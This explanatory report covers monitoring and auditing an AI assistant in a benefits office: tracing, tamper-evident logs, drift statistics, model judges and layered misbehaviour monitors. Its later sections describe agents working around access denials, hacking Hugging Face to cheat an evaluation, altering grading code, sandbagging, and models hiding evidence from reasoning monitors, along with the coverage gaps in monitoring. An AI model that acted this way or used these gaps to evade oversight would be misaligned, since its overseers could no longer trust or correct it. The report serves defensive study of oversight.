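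Tail sampling waits until a request has ended before deciding whether to keep its trace. The software holds all the spans temporarily and then applies rules to the complete trace. The office could keep every refusal, every error and a random 5% of the rest, to catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule for. All six of the adviser's cases would then be kept. Tail sampling therefore suits rare failures, provided the rules select them. A rule that kept only errors would have missed the six wrongful refusals, because no software reported an error. It is safer to choose traces by their consequences for the claimant.

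Holding every span until the end takes memory, and a caseworker may not approve a draft until the next morning. The office could instead choose which spans to keep as soon as the draft is ready, and always keep the approval and payment spans.

Tail sampling also distorts any statistics that staff calculate from the stored traces. If the office refuses 10,000 of its 100,000 monthly cases, it keeps all 10,000 refusals and about 4,500 of the others. Refusals then make up 69% of the stored traces but 10% of all cases. To correct for this, staff have to count each randomly chosen trace 20 times.

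### Storage for 100,000 cases

Whether the office needs to sample depends on how much data it produces. Assume that each span's fields take 2 kilobytes, the two model calls in a case involve 15,000 tokens in total at about 4 bytes each, and the scanned form and payslip take 2 megabytes.

| Data | Per case | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields on seven spans | 14 KB | 1.4 GB | 17 GB |
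| Text to and from the model | 60 KB | 6 GB | 72 GB |
| Scanned documents | 2 MB | 200 GB | 2,400 GB |

A full year of data comes to about 2,500 gigabytes. Keeping all of it costs about $50 a month, assuming basic cloud storage at 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Services that index data for fast searching charge far more, but the office could index only the span fields. The office probably stores the scans in its case files already, in which case the trace needs only a reference to a copy that nobody can overwrite.

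An office of this size therefore has little reason to discard traces and can keep them for as long as the law requires. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that comprehensive monitoring has "significant costs", but for this office most of the cost would be staff time. Sampling makes more sense for a service with a hundred million requests a month, which would produce 7,400 gigabytes a month under the same assumptions, even without the scans.

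Agents that take many steps can produce much more text than these figures suggest. A model normally keeps no memory between calls, so the software sends the whole history again each time, and the field for input messages contains that history. If each step adds *a* tokens, step *k* sends *ka* tokens, and *n* steps send

*a* + 2*a* + … + *na* = *an*(*n* + 1)/2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and resends the full history, a 50-step task sends 1.275 million tokens, or about 5 megabytes. At 100,000 such tasks a month, that is 510 gigabytes. Storing only the new text at each step takes 20 gigabytes and loses nothing, provided the software can rebuild the full history and records any step at which it shortened that history to save space.

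### Making later edits visible

A record is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. Many audit systems therefore use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that have the same fingerprint.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling which tools an agent may use, links its log entries in a hash chain. Entry number *i* contains its content *mᵢ*, the previous entry's hash *hᵢ₋₁*, and its own hash:

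*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁*, *i*, *mᵢ*)

Suppose entry 4,012 shows that the model received the old record, and someone changes "old" to "current". Anyone who recalculates the entry's hash will find that it no longer matches the stored one. If the person also replaces the stored hash, the new one won't match the copy in entry 4,013. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate and replace every hash from entry 4,012 to the end of the log.

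An administrator with full control of the log could quickly change an entry and recompute the hashes after it, and the new chain would pass every check. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. The benefits office could send this hash to its auditor each midnight. If someone then rewrote an earlier entry, the recomputed hash would not match the auditor's copy. Entries written since the last midnight would not have this protection.

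*aiAuthZ* lets the office delete a claimant's data from a log that nobody can otherwise edit. It calculates each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the office can erase the text, keep the fingerprint, and still verify the chain.

### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only what the software recorded. *Traccia* adds a ledger of hashes to OpenTelemetry traces, which would reveal a later edit, but if a payment system never emitted a span, there is nothing to hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, guarantees the integrity of the events it receives but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that it receives all of them.

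*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that a log that shows no violations cannot establish that an agent obeyed the rules. It compares two offices with identical logs. The assistant in the first office did nothing wrong, while the one in the second also stopped a payment without permission, which the software did not record. Every signature and hash is valid in both logs, so no check on them can tell the two offices apart. A log can still prove that an agent broke the rules if it contains one authentic entry of a violation and there is a full list of the permissions granted.

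The same work cites an experiment on an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent. Researchers tampered with the log that the harness kept about itself, omitting some events and inventing others. A hash chain over that log detected none of the 28 changes, because the harness had hashed the false entries in the same way as the true ones. A log kept outside the harness detected all 28. The test was small, but its results match what the argument predicts.

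Records can also go missing without anyone being dishonest. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a chain missing its newest entries still passes verification, because every remaining link is intact. Keeping a complete record is hardest when a system is under stress, and several published designs let the agent continue when logging fails. A system might therefore lose its records during the same busy period in which it makes most of its mistakes.

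*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a separate recorder at each of five points that an agent has to pass through to act: calling a model, using a tool, messaging another agent, writing to memory and delegating work. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from 316 to 318 shows that one is missing. This works only on routes that have a recorder. If an agent can reach a payment system by another route, its actions there will leave no gap in the numbering.

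The benefits office can make a simpler check with records it already has. Each night, it can compare the payment system's own list of changes with its traces. If the payment system lists 412 changes and the traces contain 409, staff have three to investigate. Over time, these counts also measure how complete the traces are. For payments, the office could also require the software to store a record of each change before making it. A log outage would then delay payments, including ones that claimants urgently need, so the office would need a way to make them manually. Drafting could continue during the outage, since a draft has no effect until a caseworker approves it.

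## How is a decline in quality detected?

With full traces, the benefits office can reconstruct any single case, but it also needs to know whether its assistant is getting worse overall. Suppose 4% of the drafts are normally wrong. If that share rose to 8% over a few months, no single case would reveal the change. The traces alone can't show whether this has happened, because they contain the decision the assistant drafted but not the one it should have drafted. The methods below are for finding changes across many cases. Rare harmful actions need different methods because they barely affect averages.

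### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of drift:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a factory closes and the office gets twice as many claims from people who have just lost a job.
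- Label shift: the mix of right answers changes, but the cases with each answer look the same as before. In flu season, a hospital sees more flu patients, with the usual symptoms.
- Concept drift: the right answer for the same input changes. If the government lowers the savings limit on 1 October, some applications that deserved approval in September now deserve refusal.

Software can detect covariate shift from the traces by comparing this month's applications with last month's. Concept drift is harder to detect. Suppose the limit changes in October, but that month's applications look just like September's. The assistant, still applying the old limit, drafts the same decisions, so any number the office calculates from inputs and outputs will be the same as if the limit had not changed. Like Kalman's speedometer, the traces lack the necessary measurement. The office needs ground truth, meaning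 an independent finding of the right decision in at least some cases.

Ground truth often comes late or never. A claimant who appeals against a wrongful refusal may wait months for a ruling, and one who gives up never gets one. Few people appeal against a payment they should not have received. Dolin and colleagues describe the same problem in hospitals and discuss substitute measures, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. The office's obvious substitute is the share of drafts that caseworkers reject, but if caseworkers start reading less carefully, rejections will fall while errors rise.

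Dolin and colleagues cite a review finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiments. It covers predictive models, such as risk scores, and leaves out language models, but its definitions apply to both.

### The population stability index

A common measure of change in the inputs is the population stability index. The office divides some feature of its claims into bins, then compares each bin's expected share *e*, from a reference period, with its actual share *a* this month:

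index = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Here is an invented example for claimants' monthly income.

| Monthly income | Expected share *e* | Actual share *a* | (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.041 |
| Under $1,000 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.011 |
| Over $2,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.069 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.128 |

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so no term is negative and changes in different bins can't cancel out. By convention, analysts treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change, which makes 0.128 a moderate change. These cut-offs ignore sample size. With ten bins and only 100 new cases, chance alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average.

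A high index does not necessarily mean harm. If the assistant handles higher and lower incomes equally well, the shift in the table does not change the error rate, and if it handles higher incomes better, the error rate falls.

A low index does not guarantee safety either. Suppose the share of claimants with two database records doubles from 1% to 2%. The index for "one record or two" is only 0.007, even though another 1,000 people a month are exposed to the fault that causes wrongful refusals. The index is easy to compute and useful for deciding where to look, but it does not measure quality.

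### Grading a random sample

The direct way to measure quality is to have experienced staff grade a random sample of drafts. Grading 50 each working day at five minutes apiece takes about four hours a day and yields about 1,000 grades a month. If the true error rate is 3.9%, the monthly estimate has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 percentage points. A monthly sample of this size would reveal a rise to 8% but probably not to 4.5%.

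The sample of drafts has to be random, because complaints over-represent people who know how to complain, and rejected drafts exclude every error that a caseworker missed. A new restriction on the assistant can also distort the comparison between months, because the drafts it prevents no longer appear in the sample.

An average can hide a serious decline in a small group. If claimants with two records make up 1% of cases and their error rate rises from 4% to 34%, the office makes 300 more mistakes a month, but its overall error rate rises by only 0.3 points. A random sample of 1,000 cases would include about ten from this group. If the office suspected the group, it could grade an extra 100 drafts from it. Otherwise, Dolin and colleagues suggest searching for the subgroup, above some minimum size, whose performance has fallen most. The search will always find some group that looks worse by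 chance, so staff should confirm the result on fresh cases.

They also recommend deciding in advance how large a decline matters, and testing whether the actual decline exceeds that margin. This avoids alarms over trivial changes, which become statistically significant in a large enough sample. They call the test particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but it assumes that performance has held up unless the data show otherwise, so a hospital that grades very few cases will nearly always pass. To demonstrate stability, the hospital should instead assume a decline larger than the margin unless the data rule it out.

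### Correcting the errors of a model judge

A model judge, meaning a language model that grades outputs, could grade all 100,000 drafts a month. It makes mistakes of its own, though, so the share it flags is not the share that is wrong. Two numbers describe its mistakes: its recall, which is the share of wrong drafts it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of sound drafts it leaves alone (1 minus the false-positive rate). If the true error rate is *r*, the judge flags

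flagged rate = recall × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges. If the office's judge flags 6% of drafts and has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the estimated share of wrong drafts is 0.03/0.77, or 3.9%. Of the 6,000 drafts the judge flags each month, about 3,100 are wrong and 2,900 are fine.

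The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity were 0.95, the same 6% would imply an error rate of 1.3%, and at 0.98 it would imply 5.1%. The office can only measure the judge's accuracy by comparing its grades with people's grades, so it still needs human graders. Lee and colleagues ask when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human grades alone. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

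The office's judge would fail this test too. Prediction-powered inference is a better way to use it. This method starts from the human estimate and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky sample. Suppose people find errors in 4.5% of their 1,000 drafts. The judge flags 7% of those same drafts but only 6% of the whole month's, which suggests that the sample contains too many bad drafts. The office then subtracts a fraction of the one-point difference from the human estimate. The best fraction here is about 0.51, so the estimate falls to 4.0%.

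| Method, with 1,000 human grades and a true rate of 3.9% | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±1.2 points |
| Judge's flagged rate, corrected by the formula | ±1.5 points |
| Human grades, adjusted using the judge | ±0.9 points |

The adjusted method requires human grades from the same month as the drafts under study. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula because it still works when the error rate changes, provided the judge's recall and specificity stay the same.

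A judge's error rates can also change when the model it grades changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which the model Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Its recall + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting a comparison of two models with a judge's error rates from only one of them gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. If the provider replaces the office's model, the office therefore has to measure its judge's error rates again before it can trust a before-and-after comparison.

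No formula can estimate the error rate from the results of a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch from a production agent in which the judge flagged 0% of the outputs, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula gives zero or a negative number for such a batch. An office with a judge like that would see no defects on its dashboard, whatever its actual error rate.

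### Why checking every day causes false alarms

Suppose a chart on a dashboard turns red whenever the day's result is among the worst 5% for normal days. Over 20 working days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and over a year a false alarm is almost certain. A dashboard with 20 such charts will average one false alarm a day when nothing is wrong.

Pooling the data doesn't solve this. If staff retest all the results since January each day, the tests overlap and the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still reaches about 25% after 20 tests.

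The office could make each check stricter. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over a year of 250 checks, each check can have only about a 0.02% chance of one. With 50 graded drafts a day and a normal error rate of 4%, the alarm would then go off only if at least nine drafts were wrong in one day. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the office would take about 60 working days on average to notice. This rule is slow because it treats each day separately and so ignores a run of moderately bad days. Sequential tests add up the evidence as it arrives and account for the repeated checks.

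### The CUSUM rule

The statistician E. S. Page published the best-known sequential method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. The office could run it on paper:

1. Choose the normal level and the level worth detecting. Here they are two wrong drafts in a day's 50 (4%) and four (8%).
2. Set an allowance *k* halfway between them, which is 3.
3. Start a running total *S* at 0.
4. Each day, add the number of wrong drafts and subtract *k*. If the total is below 0, reset it to 0.
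5. Raise an alarm when *S* reaches a limit *h*, here 6, then investigate and restart from 0.

In symbols, *Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − *k*), where *xₜ* is the number of wrong drafts on day *t*. In this invented run, the error rate doubles on day 5.

| Day | Wrong drafts | Minus 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
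| 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | +1 | 6, alarm |

Five days like these in a row are cause for alarm, even though no single one is. With these settings, the office would get a false alarm about once in 500 working days, or two years, and would notice a doubled error rate after about six working days on average. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm on any day with seven wrong drafts, would give a false alarm every 277 working days and take about ten days to detect the doubled rate.

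Without the reset in step 4, months of good results would build up a large negative total, and a new fault would go unnoticed until bad results had offset it. A higher limit *h* makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. CUSUM also needs prompt grades. If the office waits three months for appeal rulings, it will detect the change three months late.

### Betting that nothing has changed

CUSUM controls how often false alarms occur on average, but if it runs long enough, it will eventually raise one. Another family of tests limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Such a test can be pictured as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate has risen from 4% to 8%. Each wrong draft doubles her money (0.08/0.04), and each sound draft multiplies it by 0.92/0.96, or about 0.958. If the rate is still 4%, the bet is fair, because each draft multiplies her money by an average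 of 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 = 1. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, her chance of ever multiplying her money by *c* in a fair game is at most 1/*c*. If the office raises an alarm when she reaches $100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however often staff look and however long the test runs.

If the error rate is 8% from the start, she reaches $100 after roughly 280 graded drafts, or about six days. But after a quiet year, she would have almost nothing left and would take very long to recover. CUSUM is close to the same bet, except that someone tops her up to $1 whenever she falls below it. This lets the test detect late changes sooner, but the lifetime guarantee no longer holds.

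*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to separate harmless drift from harmful drift. It scores each new case by how far the model's prediction was from the truth, then ranks that score among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that the ranks will be uneven, for instance that large errors have become more common. Statisticians call her running fortune a conformal test martingale.

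The standard version of this test raises an alarm at any change, even a harmless one. WATCH therefore weights the earlier cases so that together they resemble the current inputs. If young claimants are now twice as common, earlier young claimants count about twice as much. The method raises an alarm only if the ranks stay uneven after this weighting. If they become even again, the inputs have changed but the model still handles them.

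A second test, run only on the inputs, helps identify the cause of an alarm. If it also detects a change, the inputs probably differ too much from past data for the weights to correct. Otherwise, concept drift is the more likely cause.

Prinster and colleagues compared the standard test with the weighted one on medical spending records, introducing a harmless change in the patients after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's predicted ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, and only the standard test raised unnecessary alarms. When the researchers brightened photographs, the weighted test raised an alarm for a severe change but not for a mild one.

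They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change, with the chance of a false alarm set at 1%. The comparison method, from Podkopaev and Ramdas, tracks the model's errors directly.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle hire | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

The weights did not cause this difference, because the standard test, which has no weights, was just as fast as WATCH. The weights reduce unnecessary alarms. The comparison method is also based on betting, but it uses data less efficiently because it has to set some aside.

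These experiments used small neural networks that predict a number or recognise an image, and the right answer was available straight after each prediction. Neither is true of the benefits office. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their theory in a later version because their original proof of the guarantee left out a necessary assumption. They report that the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

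Dolin and colleagues object to conformal monitoring in general. The standard version assumes that the order of cases doesn't matter, whereas real patients arrive in clusters by season and hospital. It also doesn't distinguish covariate shift from concept drift or identify the affected subgroup. WATCH distinguishes the two kinds of drift but doesn't identify the subgroup. For now, an office with 50 human grades a day would do better with CUSUM, which its staff can check by hand.

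### Fixed probes for a hosted model

All of these methods detect a decline only after bad results have accumulated. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the office can find out sooner by regularly sending the same questions and comparing the answers.

The simplest way to detect a decline is to rerun a set of tests. *PRISM* (2026), a system for company chatbots, reruns its full set every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, the software drafts a repaired prompt for a person to review. But a model's answers vary randomly, so if each of 100 tests passes 98% of the time, an average of two will fail each day even when quality hasn't changed. The office should therefore apply a method like CUSUM to the number of failures.

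*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of a fixed set of requests whose outcome (answer, decline, pass to a person, or authorise an action) differs between two versions of a system. Some differences may be improvements, so people have to inspect them. The measure also misses changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. The office should first run the same version twice to learn how much the outcomes differ by chance.

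*You've Changed* (2025) compares large samples of text from fixed prompts, using a test that measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions. Generating this much text costs money. DailyBench, a public project, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is a small expense for a government office but a large one for an outside researcher who wants to monitor hundreds of models.

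Shorter probes are far cheaper. In the 2025 work that found 37 suspected changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent only the letter "x" and asked for one token of output and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Almost any change to a model shifts these probabilities slightly. In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. An hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned probabilities.

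Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but on these, rounding makes the model alternate between the two tied tokens. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

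To find such prompts, they send many short random ones three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each of five of these prompts as a reference. In each later check, they send each prompt three times. If a model still gives two answers to each prompt equally often, the chance that none of the five gets more than one answer in a check is (1/4)⁵, about 0.1%.

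Researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes at eight. Together AI, which hosts one of the eight, confirmed in its changelog that on 29 January it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The other seven changes have no such direct confirmation. These were mostly cheap endpoints, so the rate may not apply to the major providers' own services. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

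A change in a probe's results does not show whether the new model is better or worse. Probes can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. When Anthropic was sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, a daily check with 15 requests would have had about an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. The company has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Anthropic also reports that the changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 did not affect the service through which other companies use its models directly, so probes sent to that service would have missed the decline.

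The benefits office should send short probes straight to the provider's model every hour and run its own test set through the whole assistant every night. If the answers to the short probes change, staff can run the test set at once. Before starting either kind of test, they should read the provider's contract, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation.

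## How are rare harmful actions caught?

Suppose in 10 of the benefits office's 100,000 monthly cases, the assistant opens the files of people who have nothing to do with the claim and copies their details into a letter. Ten cases are too few to noticeably change any average the office calculates, and a random sample of 1,000 drafts would contain none of them about 90% of the time. To catch them, the office has to check every case, and any monitor that does this will also flag some cases where nothing is wrong.

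### Why most alarms are false

The base rate is the share of cases that are harmful, which here is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the office buys a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each month, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful cases. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. When staff open an alarm, they have less than a 1% chance of finding a real problem. For a base rate *b*,

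precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. Perfect recall would catch one more harmful action a month but would not reduce the thousand false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only 9 harmless cases a month, or about 1 in every 11,000 harmless cases.

A second monitor that checks only what the first one flags gets close to this. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both monitors flag about 8 of the 10 harmful cases, along with 10 false alarms.

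| Monitors | Harmful cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two, with independent errors | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Two, where the second repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 8 to 9 | 300 | 3% |
| Two, where the second repeats all of them | 8 to 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Two monitors' errors are independent if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. This is rarely true of real monitors. For example, when three members of a family claim together, the assistant has to open three files, which will look suspicious to almost any monitor. The last two rows show that the second stage no longer removes the false alarms when the monitors make the same mistakes. It doesn't reduce the number of catches, but it never receives the harmful cases that the first monitor misses.

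### OpenAI's monitoring in March 2026

The fullest public example is OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its own staff use. These agents can reach some company systems and read the code behind some of the safeguards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports figures OpenAI published in March, when the monitoring system had been running for five months. It had checked tens of millions of sessions, each covering everything an agent did on one task. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the system, mostly in custom or local setups.

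The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Within 30 minutes of the end of each session, it read the session, gave any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity, and alerted staff. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the safeguards. No real session reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

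A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read properly. If there were 20 million sessions, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised 200,000 false alarms, so OpenAI's false-positive rate for moderate alerts must have been far lower.

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much its monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately, but those were probably the easier cases, because employees report what they notice. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several ways.

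Imperfect recall makes the absence of top-severity alerts less reassuring. The 3/*n* bound for a clean run assumes that every failure is noticed. With a recall of *R*, the bound becomes 3/(*nR*). For 20 million sessions and a recall of 90%, it is 1 in 6 million. If the recall for scheming were only 10%, it would be about 1 in 670,000.

The 30 minutes also start only when the session ends. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour task, staff may not hear about it for six and a half hours. OpenAI says a shorter delay would make the system more useful and could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

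The alerts did lead to fixes. In one case, an agent received the message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged these workarounds. It rewrote the instructions, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

### Why cheap layers come first

By October 2026, OpenAI had organised its monitoring into layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in order: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

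The order makes sense because the first layer handles the most sessions and the last layers cost the most per session. A thorough investigation can be expensive. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the help of other AI agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use to analyse the evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts. This works out to around $300 per transcript, although some transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

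If each layer passes on only what it flags, the first one limits the recall of the whole system. Operators should therefore set it to flag generously and leave later layers to remove the false alarms. Here is an invented example for the benefits office, with independent errors:

| Layer | Recall and false-positive rate | Cases it reads | Harmful cases it flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
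| Cheap filter | 99% and 10% | 100,000 | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Reviewing model | 90% and 1% | 10,000 | 8.9 | 100 |
| Investigating agent | 90% and 1% | 109 | 8.0 | 1 |

Used as a first layer, the filter cuts the reviewing model's work by 90% and misses almost no harmful cases. It would be useless to staff on its own, because 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false.

A session that bypasses the first layer bypasses all of them, so coverage matters as much as accuracy. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's outside estimate that 99.2% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's coding tool Codex was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of other internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models. If harmful sessions are spread evenly across traffic, a monitor with 90% recall and 75% coverage catches about 68% of them.

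### Activation probes

As a language model processes each token, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small formula that turns such a list into a score for one kind of behaviour. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the common version, a logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *c*)))

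Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, and *w*·*h* means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Engineers fit *w* and the constant *c* to examples that people have labelled as good or bad. The score is between 0 and 1, and the probe raises an alarm when it exceeds some threshold.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses an even simpler method to find a signal for reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, averaged the activations from examples of cheating and subtracted the average from honest examples. Suppose the activations for each example were only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for cheating and (1, 2) for honest work. The difference, (2, −1), gives the weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives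 the average cheating example a score of 5 and the average honest one a score of 0. A new session with activations (4, 1) scores 7, so it looks like cheating.

A probe could have picked up something irrelevant, such as the style of the examples. To check, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that set off the probe's signal most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps. This suggests that the signal is related to cheating in general.

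Probes take little compute because the model has already calculated the activations they read. A probe that reads 8,000 activations needs about 16,000 operations per token, while a reviewing model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion. A probe can also run while the agent is working, so it could raise an alarm hours before a review that starts when the session ends.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss, but it tested them on three open models that cheated in 50% to 96% of their runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99% when the behaviour occurs in half of runs, but 0.9% when it occurs in 1 in 10,000. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms the probes would raise when harmful actions are rare.

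The benefits office rents its model and can't see the activations, so it needs a different cheap layer of monitoring. Simple rules applied to the trace fields would handle much of this monitoring. One rule could flag every case in which the assistant opened a file belonging to someone not named in the claim. Such a rule costs almost nothing to run, and staff can see exactly why it flagged a case.

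Users' reactions are another possible signal. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was worsening. In the conversations they found, ChatGPT was about twice as likely as in others to break OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro and received code that deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user complained about the lost data.

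Doubling the base rate would help a little, raising the precision of the office's single monitor from 0.9% to 1.8%. But the person whose file the assistant wrongly opened isn't part of the conversation, so they can't react.

### What a reviewing model reads

A reviewing model reads the session as text. In March, OpenAI's reviewer received the whole history: the messages, the tool calls, their results and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

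The same action can be innocent or harmful, and the chain of thought may show which it was. If the assistant opens a neighbour's file, the tool call looks the same whether the assistant confused two people with the same surname or was following an instruction hidden in an uploaded document. Hall and Thompson describe an agent that altered the code that graded its work in a programming test. The agent had written in its reasoning that the scorer would then accept every submission, and every model that reviewed the session recognised the change as cheating.

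A model's written reasoning does not fully show how it reached its answer, and Goodfire notes that newer models appear better able to control what they write there. Operators can make this problem worse by training a model to produce reasoning that sets off fewer alarms, because the model may learn to omit the evidence while continuing the behaviour. It is safer to use the alarms to find causes, such as the badly worded instructions that OpenAI rewrote, and not to base the model's rewards on the monitor's verdicts. Some providers do not return the reasoning at all, which leaves a deployer's reviewer with only the messages and tool calls.

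Hall and Thompson tested how well five reviewing models could find misbehaviour in METR sessions where human reviewers had already labelled it. With the false-positive rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. The sandbagging figure is less certain to hold in real use, because researchers typically create such examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning.

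A 5% false-positive rate is far too high for catching rare events. In the benefits office, it would mean 5,000 false alarms a month for at most 10 real cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Those estimates are useful only when misbehaviour is fairly common. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, the office would have to know the monitor's false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, because a larger error would exceed the rate it wants to estimate.

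### Investigating agents and people

Some questions can't be answered from the session alone. In the benefits office, a reviewing model may flag the assistant for opening the file of a Mrs Okafor, who isn't named in the claim. An investigating agent with read-only access could query the case database and find that she is the claimant's landlady and signed a rent form included in the claim, which would make the flag a false alarm. If the agent found no connection, it could search the month's other traces for similar cases and give staff a short report with the evidence attached.

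This extra information also makes the layer's errors less dependent on those of earlier layers. A second model that reads the same text is likely to flag the same family claims, whereas an agent can clear them by looking up the family relationship.

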